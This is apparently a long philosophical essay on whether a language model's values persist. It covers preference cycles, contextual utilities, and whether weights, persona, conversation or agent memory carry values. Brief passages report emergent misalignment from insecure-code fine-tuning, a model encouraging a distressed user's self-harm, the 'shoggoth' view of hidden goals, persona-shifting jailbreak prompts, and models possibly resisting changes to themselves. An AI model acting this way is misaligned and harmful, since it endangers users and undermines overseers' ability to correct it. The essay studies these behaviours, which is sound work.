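| Pair | Bare question | News article | Reddit post | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library or playground | Library | Playground | Library | Library |
| Playground or bus shelter | Playground | Playground | Bus shelter | Playground |
| Bus shelter or library | Library | Bus shelter | Bus shelter | Bus shelter |

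The library beats the playground, the playground beats the bus shelter, and the bus shelter beats the library, each by two votes to one. This pattern is Condorcet's paradox, which voting theorists have known about since the eighteenth century. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings, but from three raters instead of three contexts, and shows that pooling rankings can produce a cycle even when no rater's own ranking contains one.

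Fitting a utility model to the pooled answers would not help. If all the options have equal variance, the best fit gives them equal utilities and predicts an even split for every pair. The language model would then look indifferent between projects that it ranks firmly in every context. So a cycle in pooled data doesn't show that a language model is incoherent in any one context. But Chawla and colleagues found some cycles that remained within a single wording and order, so pooling is not the only source of cycles.

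A year later, the town asks the model again in all three contexts and gets the same three rankings. Each ranking has persisted perfectly, but the model never had a single ranking of the three projects that it could have kept.

Suppose instead that only the news ranking reverses over the year, from y > z > x to x > z > y. A developer who checked only the bare question each month would have found x > y > z every time and reported no drift. Pooling all three contexts would reveal a change. The library now ranks above the playground in all three contexts and above the bus shelter in two, and the bus shelter ranks above the playground in two, so the cycle is gone. This result is misleading because the model seems to have become coherent, although it was coherent all along and has reversed its preferences in one context.

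### A ranking, a distribution or a function

Whether the model kept its values in these examples depends on what "its values" refers to. The phrase could mean one ranking, a distribution of answers around a centre, or a function that assigns a ranking to each context.

The single ranking is the simplest option, and it is what a utility model describes. It works where preferences are stable across contexts, as the preference between nuclear war and a small debt mostly is. The town's model has no single ranking, so it makes no sense to ask whether it kept one.

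Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, describe a model's values as a distribution. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, to 106 models. Each question appeared in 625 invented situations, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. They then turned the answers into scores for the ten values in Schwartz's theory. Each answer could raise or lower the score for any value the question touched on, and was weighted by the probability the model assigned to it. Each model's scores form a cloud of points with a centre and a spread.

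Zhang and colleagues use this picture to explain two behaviours that seem to conflict. "Swing" is the tendency of a model's answers to vary when someone repeats or slightly rewords a question. "Rigidity" is the model's tendency to return to the same stances across prompts and to resist correction. On their account, the answers vary around a central position that hardly changes.

Part of their evidence comes from asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji for a tweet. Even at a low temperature, more than half the tweets got inconsistent answers over five runs, while answers to mathematics problems were highly consistent. The emoji answers were also more consistent than they were accurate, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to favour certain stances. This is fairly weak evidence of a value, since a model may keep choosing the same wrong emoji because it has misread the tweet.

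They also define a model's values in a way that creates a difficulty, as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgements reflect across diverse contexts. By that definition, a model whose preferences changed with every context would have no values, so no model could count as having unstable values. Any set of scores has an average, so finding a centre doesn't settle whether a model has such a structure. In the town's case, each project comes first once, second once and third once, so its average rank is 2. The centre is therefore a three-way tie, an answer the model never gives.

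If values are a distribution, they persist only if both the centre and the spread stay the same. For two bell curves on a single score, with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, one common measure of squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Suppose a model's mean score for tradition moves from 0.6 to 0.8 and its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The squared distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05, of which 0.04, or 80 per cent, comes from the change in the mean and 0.01 from the change in the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues used a ten-dimensional version of this measure to compare models with people, and found that about 92 per cent of the squared distance came from the difference in means. The same measure could compare a model with its successor.

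A distribution leaves out which context produced which answer. If the town's model swapped its news and Reddit rankings, the pooled distribution would stay the same, but readers of the news article would get different advice. An average can hide even more. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) gives the example of a population in which benevolence becomes more important to half the people and less important to the other half, while the average stays the same.

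The results in *Do LLMs Have Values?* suggest that the description should include the context. The invented situations moved the centre in regular ways, affecting power, stimulation and hedonism most and barely affecting universalism or benevolence. In the two small models that the researchers tried to steer, prompts alone could move most of the ten values. One prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, which seems inconsistent with a centre that resists correction, at least for this value.

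### Preferences that depend on the context

A contextual utility function accounts for this by assigning each option a utility in each context, u(x, c), rather than a single utility, u(x). An ordinary utility function is the special case in which context makes no difference. Described this way, the town's model has definite preferences, which are the three rankings, each tied to its context. These preferences persisted in the year when all three rankings recurred and changed in the year when the news ranking reversed. Whether such a function should be called "values", or could be said to stay constant whatever the model did, is a separate dispute.

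The AI researcher Daniel Paleka distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. Strong preferences persist across reasonable variations in context, wording and framing. Weak preferences are tendencies that appear on average over many trials but flip under different conditions. Nottingham quotes this distinction in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, which argues that utility functions describe language models poorly. In the town's case every preference is weak, since the library beats the playground in two contexts and loses to it in the third.

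Paleka uses "persist" to mean holding across contexts, so a preference that is strong in his sense need not last over time. Retraining could replace a preference that held in every context with its opposite, held just as widely, and a weak preference could recur unchanged for years.

A forced choice between two options does not distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and let them stay neutral or abstain when stating preferences. Excluding the weak signals made stated preferences agree substantially better with revealed ones. Even with the option to abstain, a model could still state a firm preference when asked a question without context and reverse it when writing a news article.

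Nottingham objects to utility functions because models answer partly at random and because their choices depend on their state, including the earlier context and the exact prompt. Randomness alone is a weak objection, since Thurstonian utilities allow for it, but dependence on state is more serious. Nottingham proposes describing a model by the probabilities of its next actions from each state, which amounts to a function from contexts to choices. There are far too many contexts to list, so Nottingham suggests starting with a tightly restricted range of inputs and widening it very gradually. This gives near-guarantees about the part of the function that people use, without describing the whole function.

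One argument for expecting contextual preferences is based on counting the possible rankings, though it applies only if training picks among them at random. Three options have six possible rankings, so three contexts allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and only six of these have the same ranking in every context. That share becomes tiny with more options and contexts. But training evidently doesn't pick at random, since the broad order of outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues measured held across settings.

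Some evidence suggests that a model uses the same internal mechanism to rank options in different contexts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks they would choose, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked their preferences as these shifted across prompts and situations. The models may therefore have one way of representing how much they favour an option, with the context determining which options score highly. The rankings would then be related, but they could still differ from one context to another.

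Contextual preferences also affect how an agent behaves over a long task. Some arguments about dangerous AI assume an agent that wants the same thing in every situation and so pursues it to the end. An agent with contextual preferences might start a plan and then abandon it because the first steps changed its context. An observer would see its preferences change between morning and afternoon. By the definitions above, this is a failure of stability across contexts. Persistence could still be perfect, because the agent would make the same choices again if it were put back in the morning's context.

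### What rising coherence implies about persistence

A model's preferences can be coherent at two dates however much they change in between. A model could rank every outcome without cycles this year, and its successor could rank them in exactly the opposite order next year, also without cycles. Retraining can produce a smaller change, as when Mazeika and colleagues moved a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

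The survey data show a similar pattern across releases. Zhang and colleagues report that, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, the answers of newer models cluster more tightly than those of older ones, while the centre of the cluster keeps moving from one release to the next. If so, models' values are becoming more definite but still change between releases. The trend towards tighter clusters is uneven, though. In the researchers' figures, GPT-5 has a spread of 0.150, compared with 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.099 for GPT-3.5, and the two Claude models have the widest spreads. These figures come from a two-dimensional projection that can distort distances, so small differences may mean little. Some of the ranking also stayed the same across releases. Stimulation, the value placed on novelty and excitement, came first for every GPT model in the comparison from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, while second and third place changed.

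Coherence makes persistence easier to check. If a model has a cycle-free ranking of 500 outcomes on both dates, a researcher who knows the old ranking needs to retest only the 499 pairs of neighbours. If those pairs are all still in the same order, the other 124,251 pairs must be too. If the model's preferences contain cycles, the researcher has to test every pair. But models are least reliable when comparing neighbours, as the ladders of better and worse outcomes showed. A researcher would therefore do better to compare outcomes some distance apart and accept that small changes of order will go unnoticed.

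The better argument for expecting persistence is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, successive versions should have increasingly similar rankings, but because of whatever makes the models alike, such as shared training text, rather than because of their coherence. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models in how they ranked types of question, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of work. On the work tasks, models tended to resemble others of similar strength. A product line's preferences about work would then probably change as it improves from weak to strong, with smaller changes between later versions.

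## Which thing has the values: the weights, a persona or a conversation

When a company replaces one version of its assistant with another, a customer might say that the assistant's values have changed, or that the old assistant is gone and there is now a new one with the same name. The assistant's answers are consistent with both descriptions. To choose between them, we need to know what had the values and what it would take for that thing to survive the update.

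Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a broader version of this question in *Where is the Mind?*. They call it the individuation problem: which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind? They point out that the problem arises even for people who regard a model's mental states as a useful fiction. Similarly, a developer who uses "values" only as shorthand for patterns in a model's choices still has to decide which choices to count together.

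There are at least four candidates for the bearer of values, the thing whose values are in question.

| Bearer | What makes it the same bearer later | What would count as a change in its values | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same numbers | Nothing, while the numbers stay fixed | Fine-tuning that alters some of the numbers |
| The default assistant persona | The same recognisable character | The character ranks options differently | A change so large that nobody would recognise the character |
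| A conversation | One continuing exchange | A different choice later in the exchange | A switch to another model halfway through |
| A deployed agent with memory | One continuing history of work and stored notes | Different choices as the notes accumulate | A second agent that starts with a copy of the notes |

### The weights

Frozen weights determine the whole function from contexts to rankings. If the values of the weights are that function, those values can't change unless someone changes the weights. A developer could confirm that the values had stayed the same by comparing the weight files from two dates.

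This answer is definite but not very useful, because it would be the same for a model that gave sober advice all year and for one whose users discovered in June how to make it recommend violence. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a related argument, reported by Beckmann and Butlin, that the weights are not what we talk to, since a model behaves too differently across contexts for any single description to fit it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in several states, while a single chip processes many conversations at once.

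Fine-tuning raises another problem for the view that the weights have the values. If any change to the numbers makes a new set of weights, training never changes the values of anything and only replaces one thing that has values with another. That is an odd way to describe what happened when Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. We could instead count weights fine-tuned from the old ones as the same model. But two teams can fine-tune copies of one file in opposite directions, and the results can't both be the original if they differ from each other.

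### From many characters to one assistant

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described pretrained language models as simulators, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar account in terms of role play. On this view, the model can produce a vast range of characters, such as a knowledgeable physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt. The model itself has no values, and the characters don't last long enough to keep theirs over time. Ajayi and colleagues contrast this view with the claim that stable values emerge in large models.

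Later accounts give one of the characters a special role. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining gives a model its repertoire of characters, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They consider it risky to attribute values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what a character in a novel wants without supposing that the book wants anything.

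Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the side effects of training. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure code found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious character is more likely to slip security holes into someone's code, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The side effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. This fits their explanation, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

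Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one extreme view, often illustrated with a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might select personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. A developer who tracked only the Assistant's values could miss the most dangerous changes if the shoggoth view is right, but would miss nothing if the operating-system view is right.

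One experiment found signs of the Assistant's preferences in text the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered two tasks and a coin toss to decide between them, stopped it just before the result, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. In one version, heads led to the preferred task, a probability exercise, and tails led to working out how to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it was built from gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability.

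The words were the user's, so this preference wasn't confined to the Assistant character. But that doesn't prove there is a shoggoth, because training may have made any text that leads towards a harmful task less probable, whoever is speaking. A hidden agent with alien goals would also have no obvious reason to share the Assistant's preference for probability exercises.

### Where the assistant is

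If the Assistant is what has the values, it would help to know when the Assistant is answering. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and an oracle. They averaged the activity for each role, then did the same for the model answering as itself.

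The roles varied mainly along one dimension, with ghosts and bards towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default assistant lay close to the evaluators' end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the model's average activity as the default assistant minus its average activity across roles. A reply's position along this axis measures how much the model is behaving like the default assistant.

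Lu and colleagues followed this position through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

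The default persona may fade during a conversation about grief and return when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. If that persona is what has the values, an odd answer given while it is absent need not mean that the assistant's values have changed. Similarly, if a colleague answers someone's phone and gives a different opinion, the caller hasn't learned that the phone's owner changed her mind.

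Distance along the axis doesn't measure values either. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon complied with harmful requests more often. The axis can still be used to help keep a model in its usual character. When Lu and colleagues limited how far a model's activity could move away from the assistant end, without changing the weights, harmful responses to prompts designed to change its persona fell by nearly 60 per cent.

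### One way of evaluating, several personas

A model that can play an angel and a demon might have separate machinery for each character's preferences, or it might use the same machinery for both. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested this on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, starting with the default assistant. The models saw two tasks at a time, from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests, and chose which to complete. The researchers fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the network's activity at the end of the task prompt:

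predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers describing the activity, and w and b are what the probe learns. The researchers call w the preference vector, because it is the direction in which activity shifts as a task becomes more attractive.

On tasks held back from training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers also left out whole topics, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A comparison probe, which had access only to a separate program's encoding of the text, predicted the utilities less well. This suggests that the original probe was doing more than recognising subject matter, such as the difference between an algebra problem and a phishing email.

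The researchers then tested whether changing the activity changed the choices. They added the preference vector to the activity for one task in a pair and subtracted it for the other. Gemma chose a task about 99 per cent of the time under the strongest push in its favour, and about 1 per cent of the time under the strongest push against it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

They then had Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and supplied replies that carried out the requests. On average, the probe scored the harmful requests 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under Kross. The text-only probe scored the harmful requests lower in both cases, so the reversal seems to come from how Gemma evaluated the requests and not just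 from the words in the prompt.

The last test compared personas across the whole range of tasks. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with his utilities too. Yet the assistant's probe, applied to Gemma's activity while it played Kross, predicted his utilities with a correlation of 0.243. The probe is a poor guide to Kross's utilities, since it accounts for only about 6 per cent of their variation (0.243²), but the important result is that the correlation is positive. The researchers applied each of seven personas' probes to the other six personas, and in all 42 cases the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' utilities would suggest.

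If a single agent underlay all the personas, its preferences might bias every probe's predictions in the same direction. The researchers found no clear sign of this. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the preferences of the persona that supplied its training data. After the researchers accounted for that persona and the one being predicted, the predictions resembled a mathematician's preferences slightly more than the default assistant's.

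Personas therefore seem to share some machinery for evaluating options but have different preferences, much as two restaurant critics can use the same five-star scale and rate the same restaurants differently. The machinery could stay the same over time while the preferences changed completely, so finding the same preference vector in two versions of a model would be weak evidence that they valued the same things.

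The evidence for sharing is strongest in Gemma and for personas created by a prompt. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under Kross but did not clearly reverse, and pushing along the vector didn't control the model's choices. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in the weights. The assistant's probe predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and the same was true of the sadist's probe for the assistant's preferences (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Probes did carry over to fine-tuned characters in a much smaller Llama model. Fine-tuning may sometimes create new mechanisms for evaluation, and larger models may have more capacity to keep their personas separate.

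### A changed character or a new one

A persona is harder to follow over time than a file of weights. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable profiles of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. If a persona's values are part of what identifies it, losing them would make it a different persona. "The assistant has kept its values" would then be true for as long as that persona existed. Ajayi and colleagues mention the similar idea that a person whose values change radically has in some meaningful sense become a different person.

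One way round this is to define the default assistant as whichever character answers when nobody has asked for another, much as "the mayor" means whoever holds the office. "The mayor has become keener on cycling" could mean that one person changed her mind or that the voters elected someone else, and the difference may not matter to someone who only wants more cycle lanes. In this sense, the default assistant's values can change when a developer retrains the model, and we can check them without a theory of personal identity. Different models do seem to have different default characters. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the traits closest to Gemma's default included "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's included "strategic" and "diplomatic".

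Beckmann and Butlin look for natural boundaries between personas. They suggest that a model's activity tends to settle into a few distinct regions, so that a shift within a region would be like a change of mood and a shift between regions like a change of character. The malicious persona may be one such region. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports changed in very similar ways, as if they had moved into the same region, and a model that has become malicious during a conversation is difficult to return to its earlier behavior.

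The boundaries of the assistant's region are less certain. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the region holds the model in place, because it takes pressure from a user to move the model out. But Lu and colleagues describe models as only loosely tethered to the assistant, and the strong influence of the latest message also suggests that the hold is weak. Without clear boundaries, it is partly a matter of convention how much a persona can change before it becomes a different one.

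### A conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, someone who asks for help with a broken bicycle on Monday and returns to the same conversation on Friday is talking to the same quasi-agent. Its values have changed if it makes a different choice on Friday than it did on Monday without having learned anything relevant.

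Anthropic describes a conversation in which a simulated user in emotional distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B. The model gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion, and when the user hinted at self-harm, it enthusiastically supported the idea. The weights stayed the same throughout. The default assistant's values may have stayed the same too, if a different character had taken over by the end. But if the values belonged to the conversation as a whole, they changed drastically.

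There is disagreement about whether a conversation is unified enough to have values. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript, and that the appearance of a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores some of its internal activity for every earlier word and draws on it when choosing the next. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Before Claude had written any of the line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", though the transcript contained no sign of this plan. That activity then guided the line towards ending with "rabbit".

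They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They pushed the stored activity for the model's earlier replies about 15 per cent towards the assistant persona, without changing the transcript. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the adjustment and a "language model" every time with it. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a persona carries over from one reply to the next partly through this stored activity.

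Switching models during a conversation raises a problem because the new model can't use the old one's stored activity. It has to read the transcript and build its own, and might end the rhyme with "habit" instead. Chalmers holds that the same quasi-agent continues, since the new model takes over the conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another. If the advice about the bicycle changes after the switch, Chalmers could say the quasi-agent changed its values, but Beckmann and Butlin would say the user is now talking to something else. They think the same mind continues when a conversation moves to another server running the same model, because the rebuilt activity is almost identical.

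Beckmann and Butlin are less sure about a change of character within one model. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet most people consider him one man who changed. Similarly, a model that turns malicious halfway through a conversation still has access to everything that came before. But they also take seriously the view that each persona is a separate mind. On one version of that view, a single mind can span several conversations, so a user who loses her account and later gets the same persona from the same model has, in a sense, got her old companion back.

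Most conversations end within hours, so unless someone resumes one much later, a conversation is too short to be the thing whose values we compare from one year to the next.

### An agent that keeps notes

Memory can connect many conversations. Suppose an agent orders supplies for an allotment society. Its weights stay frozen from January to June, but it saves notes after each order and rereads them before the next. In January, with no notes, it chooses cheap slug pellets over copper tape. By June it has notes about two dead hedgehogs, a quarrel at the annual meeting and a treasurer who was pleased with a more expensive but safer order, and it now chooses the tape.

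Let u(x; W, N) be the utility of option x for an agent with weights W and notes N. Then

- in January, u(pellets; W, N₁) > u(tape; W, N₁)
- in June, u(tape; W, N₂) > u(pellets; W, N₂).

W is the same in both lines, so the values of the weights have not changed. A fresh copy without notes would still order the pellets, so a developer who tested one would find no change either. But the society relies on the agent with the notes, whose choices have changed.

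Whether the agent's values have changed depends on how the notes influenced it. The dead hedgehogs are evidence about what the pellets do, and an agent that had always cared about hedgehogs could change its order after learning of them. The treasurer's reaction is evidence of what the society wants. But suppose the agent had also written, "I put wildlife before cost." This note describes a priority, and an agent that reads it before every order may come to act on it, whether or not it was accurate when written. Of the three notes, this one would be the most likely to have changed the agent's values.

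A single sentence of this kind can make a measurable difference. Another experiment in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gave the models ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence. For example, one version described someone fascinated by TED talks on AI, and another described someone who found them painfully dull. When the researchers compared such versions, the probe ranked the task related to the changed sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The sentences came from the researchers rather than the models' own notes, so this is only indirect evidence about agents with memory.

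The June agent is presumably the same one as in January because it has a continuous history of orders and notes. But that history no longer identifies a single agent if a neighbouring society starts its own with a copy of the notes. Both agents would then have the same past, and by autumn they may want different things. If the notes were deleted, the agent would go back to ordering pellets, and one could say either that it had recovered its old values or that the society had lost its agent and started again with a new one.

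The developer might also replace the weights and leave the notes alone. The society would probably say that its agent had received an upgrade. If the orders then changed, the new weights would be the likely cause, but only if the notes were the same. Jhaveri and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned the model on its own narrated solutions, then gave the fine-tuned and original versions the same record of rejected answers. The fine-tuned version still showed less frustration, so the difference came from the weights. Giving one set of weights the January notes and then the June notes would isolate the effect of memory.

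The society and the developer may need to track different bearers of values. The society cares about the agent that places its orders, while a developer who publishes a model's weights has to consider every persona that users might draw out of them. Some philosophers, including Max Jones, James Ladyman and Ryan Nefdt, argue that the right way to count language models varies with the context. Someone who reports that a model has kept its values should therefore say which bearer they tested.

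Models may also differ in what they take themselves to be. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) explores the identities a model could adopt and the consequences of each. Jhaveri and colleagues cite it as a sign that models favour coherent identities when these are available. A model's identity could matter for safety if models come to resist changes to themselves. An agent that identified with its weights might object to fine-tuning but not to losing its notes, while one that identified with its notes might accept new weights as long as it kept the notes.

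## The argument that the question presupposes stable values

Suppose someone has decided which bearer to track, such as a company's default assistant, and asks whether its values are the same as a year ago. There is an argument that this question has no answer for any current model:

1. "Its values are the same as before" is true or false only if the assistant has definite values at both times.
2. The assistant has definite values only if its preferences are largely stable across contexts.
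3. The preferences of current models are not largely stable across contexts.

It follows that, for current models, the statement "its values have stayed the same" is neither true nor false, and the same holds for "its values have changed".

### False, or neither true nor false

The first premise relies on Strawson's account of sentences like "The king of France is bald." *Strawson* (Cohen 2008) explains that he distinguished a sentence from the uses people make of it. This sentence is meaningful, and someone who used it in 1650 could have said something true or false. Someone who uses it today, when France has no king, says nothing true or false. Likewise, "its values are the same as before" would be meaningful, and it might be true of one model, false of another, and neither true nor false of a model with no definite values.

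Cohen regards these gaps as the main weakness of Strawson's theory, because Strawson has to explain why a meaningful sentence sometimes fails to be true or false. His explanation works best for words like "she" and "now", which refer to different things on different occasions. If someone points at an empty chair and says "She is on fire", the speaker has misused "she", so it seems natural to say that the speaker has stated nothing. In the statement about the assistant, "its" and "before" do refer to something, but there may be no values to refer to, and Strawson's explanation is less convincing for that kind of failure.

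*On Denoting* (Russell, 1905) analyses "the king of France is bald" as the claim that France has exactly one king and he is bald, which is false if France has no king or several. On this analysis, "its values are the same as before" means that the assistant has exactly one set of values now, had exactly one before, and the two sets match. That claim would be false of an assistant that had one set of values for news articles and another for Reddit posts, even if neither set had changed in years.

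Denying the statement is then ambiguous. "Its values are not the same as before" could mean that the assistant had one set of values before, has one now, and the two differ, which is false if it has no values or several sets. It could also mean only that the original statement is false, and the denial would then be true.

Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, calls the choice between "false" and "neither true nor false" purely verbal. He imagines a country that bars people from public office if they consider it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist who took office on the grounds that he considered the statement neither true nor false would seem rather shifty. A software supplier could be shifty in the same way if its contract required it to warn hospitals whenever the statement "the model's values are unchanged" was false. If the model had no definite values,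 the supplier could call the statement neither true nor false and stay silent, although the hospitals would presumably want a warning then too.

According to *Is There a Uniform Explanation for Strawsonian Contrast Cases?* (Vecsey, 2018), Strawson noticed in 1964 that people do not always hesitate to call a sentence about a nonexistent king false. "New Zealand was visited yesterday by the king of France" sounds simply false, and Strawson thought this was because the sentence is about New Zealand. The linguist Kai von Fintel proposed instead that hearers can check such sentences another way, for example against a list of the country's visitors. Vecsey argues that neither account explains every example, but the observation also applies to claims about a model's values. If there was no update in March, anyone can reject "the March update changed the assistant's values" without having a view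 on whether the assistant has values.

The choice between Russell and Strawson therefore makes little difference to the argument, since both accounts require the assistant to have had values it could keep.

### When every reasonable definition agrees

The first premise is less secure if the word "values" is vague. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) invents a word, "nice", for whole numbers. Every number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. The definition doesn't settle whether 14 is nice, but we could extend it so that it does. This differs from a failed presupposition, such as that France has a king, which no decision about words could make true.

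On Fine's account, a vague statement is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the results differ. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism. In *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, Varzi (2007) explains that a statement's lack of precision does no harm if every admissible way of making it precise gives the same answer.

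The town's model from earlier ranked three projects differently in a direct answer, a news article and a Reddit post. So "its values" could mean the ranking it gives when asked directly, whichever project in each pair it ranks higher in most contexts, or all three rankings, each tied to its context.

| What happened over the year | Ranking when asked directly | Winner of each pair in most contexts | Ranking in each context | "Its values are the same" |
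|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rankings recurred | Same | Same | Same | True |
| The news and Reddit rankings swapped | Same | Same | Changed | Neither |
| All three rankings reversed | Changed | Changed | Changed | False |

In the first row, the statement is true even though the model never had a single ranking of the projects. So a statement about a model's values may be true even if those values are not definite, as long as every reasonable candidate for them gives the same answer.

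In the middle row, it is still definitely true that the model's values have either stayed the same or changed, although neither half of that statement is true by itself. Fine describes a similar case, a blob on the border between pink and red. It is not definitely pink and not definitely red, but it is definitely one or the other, because it falls on one side of the line wherever we draw it.

This depends on which definitions are admissible, a question Varzi calls notoriously difficult. Someone who believes that values must hold across contexts would reject all three definitions in the table. They would say that the town's model has no values concerning these projects, and that more careful wording would not give it any. Their disagreement with the supervaluationist is about the second premise.

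### Parfit's empty questions

A question about sameness can also go wrong by being empty, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He imagines an operation that replaces some of his cells with exact duplicates. If it replaces none, the person who wakes up is Parfit, and if it replaces all of them, that person may be a mere replica. Somewhere in between, perhaps at 50 per cent, he thinks it is neither true nor false that the person would be him. He calls the question empty because someone could know everything that happened without answering it, and the rival answers describe the same events in different words.

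*The Identity of Animals and People* (Broadview Press, 2011) retells a more everyday example of Parfit's. A club stops meeting, and several years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. They can decide whether it is the same club, but their decision would be arbitrary. Parfit (1982) notes that nations are similar, because their survival consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, which come in degrees.

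Suppose a researcher has recorded how the town's model chooses in every context on both dates, and finds that the news and Reddit rankings have swapped. If someone asked her whether the model had kept its values, she would have no more choices to investigate and could only decide how to use the word "values".

An empty question can still have an answer. In Parfit's example, we know that several trees grow together on a hill, then learn that they make up a copse. The copse exists, but we have learned nothing new about the trees. Similarly, one could think that "the same values" is only a label for a pattern of choices and still apply it correctly in most cases. The argument has a stronger conclusion, that the label neither applies nor fails to apply.

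Parfit's cases also differ from this one because they concern whether something is numerically the same, as a white billiard ball is still the same ball after someone paints it red. Asking whether a model has kept its values is more like asking whether the ball is still white. The answer is not usually arbitrary, although it can be if nobody has said which rankings to compare or how much change to allow.

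People usually ask about a model's values because they do not know how it will choose. Parfit makes the same point about death, noting that someone who asks whether he is about to die normally wants to know what will happen to his body. Such a question becomes a question about words only when we know the other facts, and some of those facts may lie outside the case. For example, whether a strange change in an animal is growth or reproduction may depend on how its species normally develops, which biologists might still have to discover. Likewise, research on how models represent preferences might give us a reason to treat two rankings as products of the same values.

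### A fixed rule and frozen weights

An obvious reply to the second premise, that definite values require stable preferences, is that values could be a rule that ranks options differently in different contexts. A judge who is lenient with first offenders and severe with repeat offenders still has values, and we can ask whether her approach has stayed the same.

The reply is that a model with frozen weights would keep any such rule automatically, because the weights determine how it ranks the options in every context. That would be true of any model, even one that chose at random. A weathervane also follows a fixed rule as it turns with the wind, but nobody would say this gives it stable values.

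The rejoinder applies only while the model's weights stay the same. If a developer retrains the model, the new weights may produce different rankings, so it is no longer trivial to say that the new version ranks the library, playground and bus shelter as the old one did in all three contexts.

Even if the developer counts only requests for news articles, the ranking in those articles still cannot change while the weights are frozen. The restriction does help, though, because nobody could write down a rule that covers every possible prompt, but the model may well rank the three projects in the same order whether the article is about a flood or a football club. Frozen weights don't guarantee this consistency, so it would be a discovery about the model, and it would satisfy the second premise for news articles.

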